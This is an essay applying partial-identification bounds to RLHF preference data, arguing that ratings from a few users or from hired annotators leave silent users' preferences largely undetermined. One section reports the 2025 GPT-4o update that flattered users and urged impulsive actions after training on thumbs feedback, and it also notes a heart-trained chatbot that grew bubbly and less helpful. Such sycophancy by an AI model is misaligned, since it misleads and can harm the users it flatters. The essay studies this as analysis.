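# What preference data can tell us about users who never gave feedback

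## What is the problem, and which terms does it need?

Developers train AI chatbots partly on human preferences. People compare two responses to the same message and mark the better one, and training then makes responses like the ones they chose more likely. Far fewer people give this feedback than use the finished model, and most users never rate anything. Learning about those users' welfare from other people's ratings is largely a problem of missing data. Econometrics, the study of how to draw conclusions from economic and social data, has a branch for such problems called partial identification. When the data don't determine a single answer, researchers in this field report the range of answers the data allow.

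Suppose a user tells a chatbot that they have had a fever of 39 degrees for two days and asks what to do. The model has two candidate answers. Answer *a* briefly explains how to manage the fever at home and lists the signs that would make it urgent. Answer *b* goes through the possible causes and advises seeing a doctor that day. Ten people compare the two, and seven prefer *a*. After being trained on these comparisons, the model gives *a* or something close to it to people who ask this question.

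There may be many users who never gave feedback. More than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT healthcare questions, according to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026). Seven in ten of the health conversations happen outside clinic hours, and in late 2025 about 580,000 messages a week came from parts of the United States more than thirty minutes' drive from a general hospital. The better answer for a person plausibly depends on circumstances like these, and on their age, other illnesses and ability to judge warning signs, and the ten raters may have differed from that person in all of these ways.

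### From comparisons to a policy

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps: train a language model that can follow a user's question, collect preference data and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the language model against the reward model. RLHF is now one of several training stages. Developers also train on written demonstrations and, where a program can check an answer, on verified correctness. Lambert says preference training mainly shapes style, along with subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. How cautious a health answer should be seems to be one of these preferences.

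Each comparison consists of a prompt, the answer the rater chose and the answer the rater passed over. To turn comparisons into scores, developers need an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers *a* to *b* with probability

P(*a* over *b*) = σ(u(*a*) − u(*b*)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

and u(*a*) is the utility the person gets from answer *a*. Equal utilities give an even chance. A gap of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a gap of 3 gives 95.

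Developers then look for the reward function r that makes the recorded choices most probable, which means maximising the average of log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all comparisons. For the fever question on its own, a split of seven to three gives r(*a*) − r(*b*) = ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Only this gap has meaning because, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) points out, adding the same amount to both scores leaves the likelihood unchanged. In practice the reward model is a language model that outputs a single number, so it also scores answers that nobody compared, and the seven votes for *a* can affect how the chatbot answers quite different questions.

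The last step adjusts the policy, the model's rule for choosing responses. Developers maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new policy has moved from the model before this step. If answers *a* and *b* start out equally likely, the optimal policy favours *a* by odds of (7/3)^(1/τ) to 1. At τ = 1 the chatbot gives answer *a* 70 per cent of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. At τ = 0.2 the odds are about 69 to 1, so nearly every user gets answer *a*, even though three in ten raters thought it was worse.

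Users enter this calculation only through their prompts, because the expected reward is an average over the questions they send. The scores come from the raters, so the developers are maximising the raters' utility averaged over the users' questions. Nothing in the derivation links the raters' utilities to the users', so the step from one group to the other is made here without argument.

The step is easy to miss because a different simplification comes before it. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) starts with a separate utility function for each annotator, then describes the standard procedure of fitting one reward function to everyone's pooled choices. According to *PEBS* (2026), the result fits the average rater but matches no individual rater. Because the notation no longer includes the annotator, the reward looks like a property of the answer, and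 "human preferences" can refer to raters or to users without anyone specifying which. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same ambiguity. Liu and colleagues do include annotator differences and distribution shift in their list of statistical problems that RLHF raises.

Pooling also determines how we interpret disagreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the common abstraction as a single stable probability that one response beats another, with disagreement as noise around it. This treats the three people who preferred *b* as chance variation, when they might equally be the three with a heart condition.

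### Notation

We consider one fixed prompt and two fixed answers. The target population is the people who will use the deployed model and whose welfare is at issue.

- S = 1 if a person gave feedback, and S = 0 if not. Members of the target population with S = 0 are the silent users.
- p is the share of the target population with S = 1.
- q is the choice share among those who gave feedback, that is, the fraction who prefer *a* to *b*.
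- q₀ is the choice share among silent users.
- θ is the choice share in the whole target population.

These quantities fit together by simple averaging:

θ = p·q + (1 − p)·q₀

A company can estimate p and q from its own records, with only sampling error, but the records contain no information about q₀. Anyone who treats q as θ assumes that q₀ = q, or that the silent users are too few to matter.

Population welfare is a separate quantity, the average utility that the target population gets from a policy. The choice share reflects how many people prefer *a* but not how much it matters to each of them, so even knowing θ exactly could leave welfare undetermined.

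### Silent users and stand-in annotators

Discussions of unrepresentative feedback often merge two situations that differ in what p can be.

In one of them the raters are themselves users, and others like them did not respond. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes training on "Love Reactions", a heart emoji that users can attach to a response, and calls them inherently sparse. (A user who gives a heart is judging one response rather than comparing two, but the missing-data problem has the same form, with "approves of *a*" in place of "prefers *a* to *b*".) Here p is positive, usually small, and the company can measure it. But users do not respond at random. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot trained in production, reports that users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final, concrete answer. Reward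 models trained on these thumbs consequently favoured long answers over clarifying questions. In the fever case, a question about the user's age or other illnesses might be the most useful thing the chatbot could write, but few users would give it a thumbs-up.

A missing reaction is also weak evidence of dislike. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) gives the example of copying text as a sign of approval. People copy a satisfying answer to a factual question, but in open conversation they rarely copy anything, whether or not they are satisfied.

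In the other situation, the company pays annotators to judge on users' behalf. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that these annotators work inside managed production systems, often as crowdworkers or through contractors. They may not use the chatbot at all. If none of them does, and no user gives feedback, p is zero. The averaging formula then reduces to θ = q₀, and q drops out because it describes people outside the target population. A million labels from a contractor's workforce can give a precise estimate of q, but they don't improve the estimate of θ without an assumption that connects the two groups. Labels from annotators who use the chatbot at home are also of limited help, because at work they judge someone else's fever under someone else's instructions, and their labels may differ from the choices they would make when ill.

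Many systems use both user reactions and annotator preferences. *CharacterFlywheel* found in a small study that its models of user reactions correlated highly with its preference reward model, which is some evidence that neither source is idiosyncratic. But people who never react are missing from the reactions and may also be missing from the annotator pool, so the two sources could agree closely and both be wrong about them.

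### Why more ratings may not help

Suppose that 2 per cent of users respond and that 70 per cent of those prefer *a*. The standard error of the estimate of q, √(q(1 − q)/n), is about 4.6 percentage points with 100 respondents and about 0.05 points with a million. This is sampling error, and more ratings reduce it at a known rate.

If the service doubles in size, it will collect twice as many ratings, but the other 98 per cent of its users will still be silent. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) gives missing outcomes of this sort as a simple and important example of an identification problem, one that persists however large the sample grows. In 1949 the economist Tjalling Koopmans proposed a thought experiment to separate identification problems from sampling uncertainty. He imagined a researcher who has complete knowledge of the distribution that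 generates the observations, as if from an infinite sample. Whatever the researcher still doesn't know is a matter of identification. In the example, the researcher would know that p = 0.02 and q = 0.7, but without assumptions about silent users, θ could still be anything from pq to pq + (1 − p), here 0.014 to 0.994.

Getting ratings from a larger share of users can help when getting more ratings from the same share cannot. We could learn far more about θ from a million ratings by half of all users than from a million by 2% of users, although the sampling error of q would be the same.

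Averaging more labels cancels independent errors centred on the true preference, but it doesn't remove a bias that annotators share, just as it doesn't remove the error from missing feedback. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions may create such a bias by shifting what annotators reward in a common direction. They offer this as a hypothesis to test and have not shown that it happens.

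The *identified set* for θ contains every value consistent with the stated assumptions and unlimited data of the given kind. The data and assumptions *point-identify* θ if the set has one member, and *partially identify* it if the set has more than one member but excludes some logically possible values. The set depends on both the data and the assumptions. For example, assuming q₀ = q gives θ = 0.7, while the same records without any assumption about q₀ leave nearly the whole interval from 0 to 1 possible. The more a researcher assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

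*Sharp bounds* are the narrowest bounds that the data and assumptions imply. In an example from Manski, records from three clinicians, taken separately, place a survival probability between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If we can credibly assume that the probability is the same for all three groups of patients, it must lie in all three intervals, so between 0.5 and 0.6. The original intervals are still correct bounds, but none of them is sharp, and reporting any one of them would overstate the uncertainty.

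### Why aim at population welfare?

A developer might reply that users' preferences were never the target. Whether that reply works depends on the role of annotators, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles they could play.

Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, whose developers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They screened annotators partly by how often the annotators agreed with the researchers, with 75 per cent agreement as a soft threshold. If the annotators' role is to extend the designers' judgment, complaints about an unrepresentative pool are misplaced, because the right annotator answers as the designers would.

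Annotators may instead supply *evidence*, in which case the best pool depends on the question. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, a pool of pharmacists is better than a cross-section of the public. Coyne adds that a wide range of annotators is valuable when the question is what would harm people, since those exposed to a harm are often best placed to foresee it. This supports a diverse pool, which proportional representation does not guarantee. If the question is what the population believes or prefers, the usual method is to sample it proportionally, and an unrepresentative pool is a direct source of error.

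The remaining role is *authority*. A randomly chosen, representative group may have standing to settle a disputed matter, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on a political controversy, much as a small legislature would. Coyne thinks a lone annotator has no such standing. The group's standing comes from being representative and from the designers' consent to be bound by its decision. An unrepresentative pool undermines this authority, probably even if its choice share happens to equal θ. Statistical correction could fix the evidence about preferences and still leave the excluded people without a say.

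So unrepresentative raters matter for authority and for evidence about preferences. For evidence about facts, the raters' competence and breadth matter more. For extension, unrepresentative raters seem to matter only if the designers' preferences refer to other people's. Coyne observes that this can happen, since designers may want precisely to track the community's judgments. A company that says it aims to help its users is in this position. It needs to know what those users prefer and how they fare, even if every annotator imitates the designers perfectly.

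Population welfare is one way to make that aim definite. Welfare economists compare policies by a social welfare function. The utilitarian version sums or averages individual welfare, so it gives a silent user the same weight as one who clicks on every response. Choosing that function is a value judgment that data cannot settle, and Manski cites Paul Samuelson's view that society, not the economist, is responsible for it. Population welfare also doesn't have to govern everything a chatbot writes. In the fever answer, the dose of paracetamol is a question of fact, and the tone may be up to the company. Whether to send people to a doctor, and how firmly, depends on what happens to the people who receive the advice, most of whom will never have rated an answer.

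## How do people who give feedback differ from those who do not?

If the 2 per cent of users who responded were a random draw from all users, q₀ would equal q apart from chance, and a company could use its ratings as they stand despite the low response rate. Selection makes ratings misleading, and it can depend on the person or the experience. Frequent users may click more than occasional ones, and the same person may click after a terrible answer and ignore a decent one. The response rate limits how much error selection can cause, since silent users have a weight of 1 − p in θ.

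### How few people respond

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied the logs of a chat assistant that Google's programmers use inside their code editor. From a pool of more than 10,000 users, it randomly sampled 372 who had made more than ten requests between March and May 2025. That threshold was based on the median, so these were the more active users. They had about 6,300 conversations with roughly 36,000 turns, and rated about 200 of those turns with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Only about 120 conversations contained a rating, so at most about 120 users rated anything, and at least two-thirds gave no thumbs-up or thumbs-down in nine weeks.

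Consumer chatbots vary more. The heart-shaped "Love Reactions" described earlier come from Meta AI, Meta's chatbot. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed an older Meta chatbot, BlenderBot 3, which American adults could try on a public website from August 2022. Its users had come to test a research system and agreed to release their conversations, so they were probably more willing than most to give ratings. Written feedback is also uncommon. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations, of which 38,992 contain written feedback, often as brief as "wrong".

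| Service and source | Kind of feedback | Share of messages | Share of conversations | Share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google coding assistant (Nam and colleagues) | Thumb up or down | 0.6% | 2% | At most about 32% |
| Meta AI (*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*) | Heart | 0.1% | – | – |
| BlenderBot 3 (Xu and colleagues) | Thumb up or down | About 4% | 19% | 31% |
| ChatGPT (Sharma and colleagues) | Written comment | – | About 4% | – |

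For BlenderBot 3, "31 per cent" and "about 4 per cent" describe the same clicks with different denominators. Which of them is p depends on the question. For a single prompt, p is the share of people who rated an answer to that prompt, because someone who once gave a thumbs-up to a poem has told the company nothing about how to answer a question about fever. The rate per message is usually a better guide to that share than the percentage of users who ever give feedback. A company could truthfully report that a third of its users give feedback even if fewer than one in a hundred of those who asked about a fever rated the answer.

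Whether users give feedback also depends on how they are asked. In *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026), researchers asked the participants in a small trial to submit feedback after each completed analysis. For the eleven participants listed, submissions came to between 67 and 100 per cent of conversations. These were specialists in a study, and ordinary users would surely comply less. But Sharma and colleagues got more frequent and better feedback from 20 people when they redesigned the chat interface to make commenting easier. Some silent users would therefore respond if the button were easier to find or if someone asked, so they shouldn't be thought of as a fixed type of person.

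### Who responds

Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. They recruited through social media, AI forums and Prolific, an online panel of paid study participants, and mainly sought people who had given feedback. As a result, 76 per cent of the sample had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, so this figure does not estimate the share of all ChatGPT users who give feedback.

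They then ran 40 chi-square tests, each of which checks whether two answers go together more than chance would explain, and adjusted the p-values for the number of tests. Cramér's V gives the strength of an association on a scale from 0 to 1. These are the results that bear most on who responds:

| Association | χ² (degrees of freedom) | Adjusted p | Cramér's V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs and frequency of use | 13.69 (4) | 0.045 | 0.17 |
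| Thumbs and age | 1.71 (3) | 0.725 | 0.06 |
| Thumbs and region | 0.71 (3) | 0.894 | 0.04 |
| Thumbs and gender | 3.16 (3) | 0.545 | 0.08 |
| Written feedback and region | 13.99 (3) | 0.023 | 0.19 |
| Confidence in giving feedback and age | 17.07 (6) | 0.045 | 0.13 |

Of the user traits tested, only frequency of use was correlated with having given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and only weakly. Younger respondents felt more confident about judging the system but were no more likely to have given either.

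The link between frequent use and giving feedback may be partly arithmetic, because the survey asked whether people had *ever* used the thumbs. If everyone had an independent 0.6 per cent chance of rating each turn, someone with ten turns would have a 6 per cent chance of having rated at least once, and someone with 97 turns, the average in the Google sample, would have a 44 per cent chance. Heavier users would therefore be more likely to have given feedback even if their temperament were no different. The difference in use still affects training, because the heavier user would also supply nearly ten times as many ratings, though both users count equally in population welfare.

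The null results for age and region deserve little weight. Only 12 of the 521 people who gave their age were 55 or older. Nine respondents lived in Asia and 23 in North America, while more than half lived in Europe. This sample could easily miss a large difference between older and younger users, or between continents.

People who ignore the thumbs buttons probably also ignore invitations to surveys about them, so we learn little from the survey about the most silent users. Even the 78 respondents who had given no feedback of any kind had agreed to answer questions about it. Of these, 27 hadn't known about the option, 21 lacked the time or interest, 17 were satisfied and saw no need, and one was dissatisfied and thought feedback would change nothing. Satisfaction is clearly related to which answers a person prefers, while not knowing about a button may not be, so even in this small group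 some reasons for silence would bias preference data and others might not. I would not infer from the 17 satisfied respondents and the one dissatisfied one that silent users are generally content, because someone who disliked ChatGPT enough to quit is unlikely to be reading AI forums.

### Recruited pools and a changing population

Paid annotators may also differ from users as a whole. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite Santy and colleagues, who found that language datasets and models align disproportionately with Western, white, college-educated and younger people. That finding covers language datasets in general, so preference data may be more or less skewed.

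A recent survey gives a rough idea of how much an online panel differs from the population of users. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, recruited 1,999 American users of AI assistants through Prolific and weighted them to match an estimate of who uses such assistants. Unequal weights make a sample less informative, by a factor called the design effect. Matching on age and education gave a design effect of 1.1, which made the sample as informative as about 1,800 equally weighted people. Matching on industry as well raised it to 1.5, equivalent to about 1,300 people. So the panel resembled users fairly well in age and education, but less well in industry. The weights can't show whether panel members differ from users in patience, health or anything else outside the weighting, and everyone on the panel is willing to answer questions for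 money.

AI products also have different users, so a feedback pool has no single population to match. Zou, of the company Profound, found that people who mainly use Claude average 33 years of age, compared with 38 for ChatGPT and 42 for Gemini. The share earning over $100,000 is 20 percentage points higher among Claude's main users than among Gemini's. A pool that matched American AI users as a whole would be too old to represent Claude's main users and too young to represent Gemini's.

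The user population can also change faster than developers replace their data. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) estimates that about 10 per cent of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, with faster growth in lower-income countries. Early adopters were disproportionately male, but Search Engine Land reports that the share of users with typically feminine names rose from 37 per cent in January 2024 to 52 per cent in July 2025. Cooper and Zafiroglu thought their sample, which was 63 per cent men, reflected ChatGPT's users in 2023, but it would not have done so two years later. Chatterji and colleagues also found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53 per cent to more than 70 per cent of use. A reward model fitted to ratings from 2023 would therefore apply the preferences of a smaller, more male group to kinds of conversation that group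 had less often.

Companies have only partial data on who their users are. For OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, a page of usage statistics updated in October 2026, analysts inferred gender from first names and used ages only for people who had stated them. To compare the gender and age of users who give feedback with those of users who don't, OpenAI would have to leave out everyone whose name is ambiguous or whose age is missing.

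### Which experiences prompt a response

Even if the people who gave feedback were representative of all users, their ratings could give a distorted picture if the experiences they rated were unusual. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) drew about 100,000 conversations at random from the Bing Copilot chatbot, and another 100,000 from conversations with at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They based most of their analysis on the random sample because of "the potential for strong selection bias" in the sample with feedback.

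Thumbs ratings did agree to some extent with a language model's judgments of whether Copilot had completed the user's task. Across types of work, the completion rates correlated with the share of positive thumbs at above 0.75. So thumbs seem to rank kinds of task in roughly the right order, with writing near the top and image generation near the bottom. But the correlation would be just as high if the share of positive thumbs were too low by the same amount for every task, and it doesn't compare rated with unrated conversations about the same task.

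Data from BlenderBot 3 come closer to that comparison, because Xu and colleagues paid crowdworkers to judge both rated and unrated replies. The crowdworkers called 90 per cent of the liked replies good, compared with 82.5 per cent of those without feedback, 53 per cent of those users had marked as "nonsensical", and 38 per cent of those marked as off topic.

When these categories are weighted by size, about 68 per cent of rated replies were good, compared with 82.5 per cent of unrated ones. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to about 7 per cent of bad replies and about 3 per cent of good ones. As a result, only 48 per cent of all thumbs were thumbs-up, even though the crowdworkers thought most of the chatbot's replies were fine. Anyone who had treated the thumbs as a fair sample would have badly underestimated the chatbot's quality.

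This is evidence that bad experiences attract ratings, at least in that system. It doesn't establish the common belief that people mostly rate very good and very bad replies, because the crowdworkers only judged replies good or bad, which doesn't distinguish excellent replies from adequate ones. Crowdworkers' judgments also don't always match users'. In *BlenderBot 3* (2022), the paper that introduced the chatbot, crowdworkers agreed with 70 per cent of users' likes and 79 per cent of their dislikes.

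Hearts on Meta AI, by contrast, cluster in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which users bond with the chatbot, and people often use one to end a chat warmly. Meta's engineers nevertheless treated every message without a heart as a negative example when they trained a model to predict hearts. They used its predictions to train chatbots, which they compared in a randomised test with real users. The version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28 per cent more of them. Starting from a rate of 0.1 per cent, that would be about three extra hearts per 10,000 messages. The chatbot's tone became noticeably more bubbly for everyone, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. We don't know what people thought of the new tone when they didn't leave a heart.

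Some experiences do not show up in ratings because their consequences come later. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant had distorted users' beliefs or led them to act against their own values. Expressions of regret are one such sign, but a person who follows bad advice and regrets it may never return to the conversation, so the paper reports its counts as a lower bound. In our fever example, a patient who stayed home a day too long because of answer *a* and ended up in hospital is unlikely to come back and rate the answer.

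### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and several other changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The post also says that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses". An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

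Before the release, OpenAI tested the model on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side, and their usage. The results were favourable. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the user data, and later called that decision wrong.

OpenAI released no comparison between people who clicked and people who didn't, so the published facts don't show that a vocal minority imposed its taste on everyone else. OpenAI also consulted usage data, which includes silent users. The more natural interpretation is that people approved of answers that didn't serve them well, which could have happened even if every user had rated every message. Hearing from more people would not be enough to fix that problem. It is also unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed,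 since OpenAI changed several things at once.

The episode does show how many people a change in training can affect. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had finished rolling out the update before it recognised the problem. Any effect that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had on the model's answers also reached people who had never given a rating.

### The missing preferences

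None of these studies asked silent users which of two answers they preferred. The closest substitutes are crowdworkers' assessments of BlenderBot's unrated replies and a language model's assessments of Copilot's unrated conversations. Cooper and Zafiroglu did reach 78 people who had given no feedback, but asked them why they hadn't.

Knowing how raters and silent users differ in traits can't fill this gap without a further assumption about how those traits relate to preferences. Daily users might click more than occasional users but agree with them entirely about the fever answers, and then the difference in clicking wouldn't matter. Raters and silent users could also have the same ages, incomes and habits and still disagree, perhaps because people with a chronic illness are too tired to rate anything. Even if a company learned from its logs that its raters are heavy users who mostly click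 after bad answers, that would still be consistent with any value of q₀ from 0 to 1.

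## What do the data show if nothing is assumed about silent users?

A company's records contain no information about q₀, the share of silent users who prefer answer *a*. But q₀ is a proportion, so it must lie between 0 and 1, and this alone limits θ, the share of all users who prefer *a*. Beginning in 1989, the economist Charles Manski built a general method on this observation.

### The bound and its proof

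The averaging formula is θ = pq + (1 − p)q₀, where p is the response rate and q is the share of respondents who prefer *a*. If every silent user prefers *b*, then q₀ = 0 and θ = pq. If every silent user prefers *a*, then q₀ = 1 and θ = pq + (1 − p). All other cases fall in between, so

pq ≤ θ ≤ pq + (1 − p)

The width of this interval is 1 − p, the share of users who are silent.

The bound is sharp if the records can't exclude any value inside it. For any t in the interval, let q₀ = (t − pq)/(1 − p). The numerator lies between 0 and 1 − p, so q₀ lies between 0 and 1. If the respondents are exactly as observed and a share q₀ of silent users prefers *a*, then θ equals t and the company's records look just as they do now. Since this works for every t, any narrower interval would leave out a value that could be true. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, proves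 a more general version for the mean of any bounded outcome by giving everyone with missing data the lowest possible value, then the highest.

For the fever question, with p = 0.02 and q = 0.7, this is the interval from 0.014 to 0.994 given earlier. The share of people who prefer *a* is 0.014 if every silent user prefers *b*, and 0.994 if every silent user prefers *a*. If 10 million people ask about a fever, at least 140,000 of them prefer *a* and at least 60,000 prefer *b*. The ratings therefore establish that neither answer suits everyone, but not which answer is more popular.

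Suppose that 60 per cent of users respond and 90 per cent of them prefer *a*. The share of all users who prefer *a* is then between 54 and 94 per cent, so *a* has a majority even if every silent user prefers *b*.

### When ratings establish a majority

The ratings establish a majority for *a* when the lower end of the interval is above one half, that is, when pq > 1/2. In other words, the people who have already chosen *a* must make up more than half of all users. Since q can't exceed 1, this is impossible unless p is above one half. By the same reasoning, a majority for *b* requires p(1 − q) > 1/2. Just above the threshold, respondents have to be almost unanimous:

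| Share of users who respond | Agreement needed among respondents |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | No level is enough |
| 55% | More than 91% |
| 60% | More than 83% |
| 75% | More than 67% |
| 90% | More than 56% |

The chatbots and coding assistants described earlier are far from this. About 31 per cent of BlenderBot 3's users ever clicked thumbs up or thumbs down. Even if all of them had rated the same pair of answers and chosen *a*, θ could be anything from 0.31 to 1.

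If all the feedback comes from paid annotators who don't use the chatbot, then no users have given feedback and p = 0. The interval is then 0 to 1, regardless of how many annotators there are or what they prefer.

### More ratings and more detail

More ratings at the same response rate reduce only the sampling error. Going from 10,000 ratings to a million cuts the standard error of q from 0.46 percentage points to 0.046, but at a response rate of 2 per cent the interval is still 98 points wide.

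Election polls have the same problem, at similar response rates. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, examine a *New York Times*/Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Callers tried more than 113,000 voters and interviewed 1,532. Among respondents who named one of the two main candidates, 54.4 per cent preferred Donald Trump, with a conventional margin of error of 2.5 points. That margin covers only sampling error. Dominitz and Manski propose a total margin of error, which also allows for the worst bias that non-response could cause:

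½√(p²/N + (1 − p)²)

Here N is the number of respondents. The formula applies to the midpoint of the interval. They recommend the midpoint as the estimate because its largest possible error is smaller than that of the respondents' own share. By this method, estimated support for Trump was 50.1 per cent, plus or minus 49.3 percentage points.

For the fever question, the midpoint is 50.4 per cent and the total margin of error is 49 points. Increasing the number of ratings from 10,000 to a million changes that margin only in the eighth decimal place. The midpoint is not evidence that users are evenly divided, because any interval that covers nearly the whole range from 0 to 100 per cent has a midpoint near 50.

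Recording more about the respondents doesn't narrow the interval either. Suppose that half of the users are under 40, and that 3 per cent of them respond, of whom 80 per cent prefer *a*. Among older users 1 per cent respond, and 40 per cent of those prefer *a*. Overall, p = 0.02 and q = 0.7, as before. Weighting the two age groups equally lowers the estimate for *a* from 70 to 60 per cent. Without assumptions, however, the share who prefer *a* lies between 0.024 and 0.994 among younger users and between 0.004 and 0.994 among older ones. Averaging these intervals gives 0.014 to 0.994 again. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting never changes the bound when nothing is known about non-respondents. It can help only when combined with an assumption about the silent users within each group.

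### Average utility

The same argument works for welfare if it is measured on a bounded scale. Comparisons do not provide utilities on such a scale, but suppose the company has them, with 0 for the worst result an answer could have for anyone and 1 for the best. If the response rate is p and respondents average m, the average over all users lies between pm and pm + (1 − p). With a response rate of 2 per cent and respondents averaging 0.8, the average over all users could be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.996.

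Manski points out that if outcomes are unbounded, we can learn nothing about the mean from the data alone, because even a small group with missing outcomes could have losses large enough to outweigh everyone else's gains. Utilities in the Bradley–Terry model have no upper or lower limit, so anyone who wants to bound population welfare must first decide how bad and how good an answer can be. For advice about a fever, the worst result may be death, and nearly all other results would then be close together near the top of the scale.

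To compare two answers, we need the average gain from getting *a* instead of *b*. Each person's gain lies between −1 and 1. If a fraction p of users respond and they gain g on average, the average gain in the whole population lies between pg − (1 − p) and pg + (1 − p). It is certain to be positive only if g > (1 − p)/p, which again requires more than half of users to respond.

This test can be much harder to meet than the majority condition. Suppose 60 per cent of users respond and 90 per cent of them prefer *a*. Suppose also that each respondent who prefers *a* gains 0.1 from it and each of the other respondents loses 0.1. Respondents then gain 0.08 on average, but g would have to exceed 0.67 to guarantee that the whole population gains on average. The population's average gain could be anything from −0.352 to 0.448, so switching everyone to *a* could make users worse off on average even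 though a majority certainly prefers it.

The bounds are more informative when two policies give most people the same answer. *Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (Byambadalai, 2022) bounds the gain from replacing one rule for assigning treatments with another. Only people whose treatment changes can gain or lose. The gain is smallest if the people who newly receive the treatment benefit least from it and the people who no longer receive it benefit most. So if an update changes a chatbot's fever answer for only 5 per cent of those who ask, average welfare can't rise or fall by more than 0.05, even if nobody gives feedback, though each person in the 5 per cent could still lose a great deal.

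Bounding median welfare doesn't require a scale with a minimum and maximum, as bounding average welfare does, but it does require a high response rate. With p = 0.6, Molinari's formulas place the population median between the 17th and 83rd percentiles of respondents' welfare. With p below one half, they place no limit on the median beyond the ends of the scale, if the scale has any.

### More than two answers

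A chatbot can usually answer a question in many ways. Voting researchers have studied how to choose among several options when ballots are missing or incomplete. An option is a *possible winner* if it wins under at least one way of filling in the missing preferences, and a *necessary winner* if it wins under every way. With two answers and majority rule, *a* is a necessary winner exactly when pq, the share of all users who gave feedback and preferred *a*, is more than 1/2.

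Suppose each user votes for one of several answers, and the answer with the most votes wins. Let p be the share of users who gave feedback. The worst case for the leading answer is that every silent user votes for its closest rival. The leader is therefore certain to win (a "necessary winner") if its lead, as a share of respondents' votes, is greater than (1 − p)/p. Any answer that trails the leader by no more than this could still win (a "possible winner"), if we count ties as wins.

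For example, if 60 per cent of users respond, and 80 per cent of them choose *a*, 15 per cent *b* and 5 per cent *c*, those choices represent 48, 9 and 3 per cent of all users. If the silent 40 per cent all preferred *b*, its share would rise to 49 per cent, just ahead of *a*. If they all preferred *c*, its share would reach only 43 per cent. So *c* cannot be the most popular answer, but either *a* or *b* could be. If half of users or fewer respond, no lead is large enough to rule out any answer.

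Treating the separate intervals for the three answers as independent would overstate the uncertainty. Answer *b* could have 49 per cent of the votes and *c* could have 43, but not both at once, because both figures count the same silent users. Molinari uses the term "outer region" for a set that contains all the possible values and perhaps some impossible ones.

Respondents' ballots are incomplete too, because a rater typically compares two answers and never sees the others. Dey and Misra (2016), in *On the Exact Amount of Missing Information*, study elections in which voters rank only some pairs of candidates. Finding which candidates could still win is easy when each voter's top choice gets one point. For many other common voting rules the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in all large cases. For several rules this is true even if each ballot leaves just one pair unranked.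 The difficulty comes from large numbers of candidates, so a company choosing among four answers wouldn't face it.

Another response to missing ballots is to design the voting rule around them. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) does this by adding virtual votes for the status quo. The rule is meant to be *safe*, meaning it never replaces the status quo when a majority of the whole electorate would keep it, and *live*, meaning the people who do vote can bring about a change if enough of them agree. (The model also includes fake voters, which we set aside here.) To guarantee safety whatever the absent voters want, the rule needs one virtual vote for each of them.

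Suppose the chatbot currently gives answer *b* and the developers propose switching to *a*. If 60 of 100 users respond and 54 of them choose *a*, the 40 virtual votes bring *b* to 46, and *a* wins. If 20 of 1,000 users respond, *a* can get at most 20 votes, against at least 980 for *b*. The developers would then keep *b* as a precaution, without evidence that most users prefer it.

Meir and colleagues prove that no voting rule can be both safe and live in this sense unless more than half of the electorate votes. But if the voters are a random draw from a very large electorate, their rule needs no virtual votes, even at low turnout. A majority turnout is needed only if the rule must allow for every possible pattern of silence.

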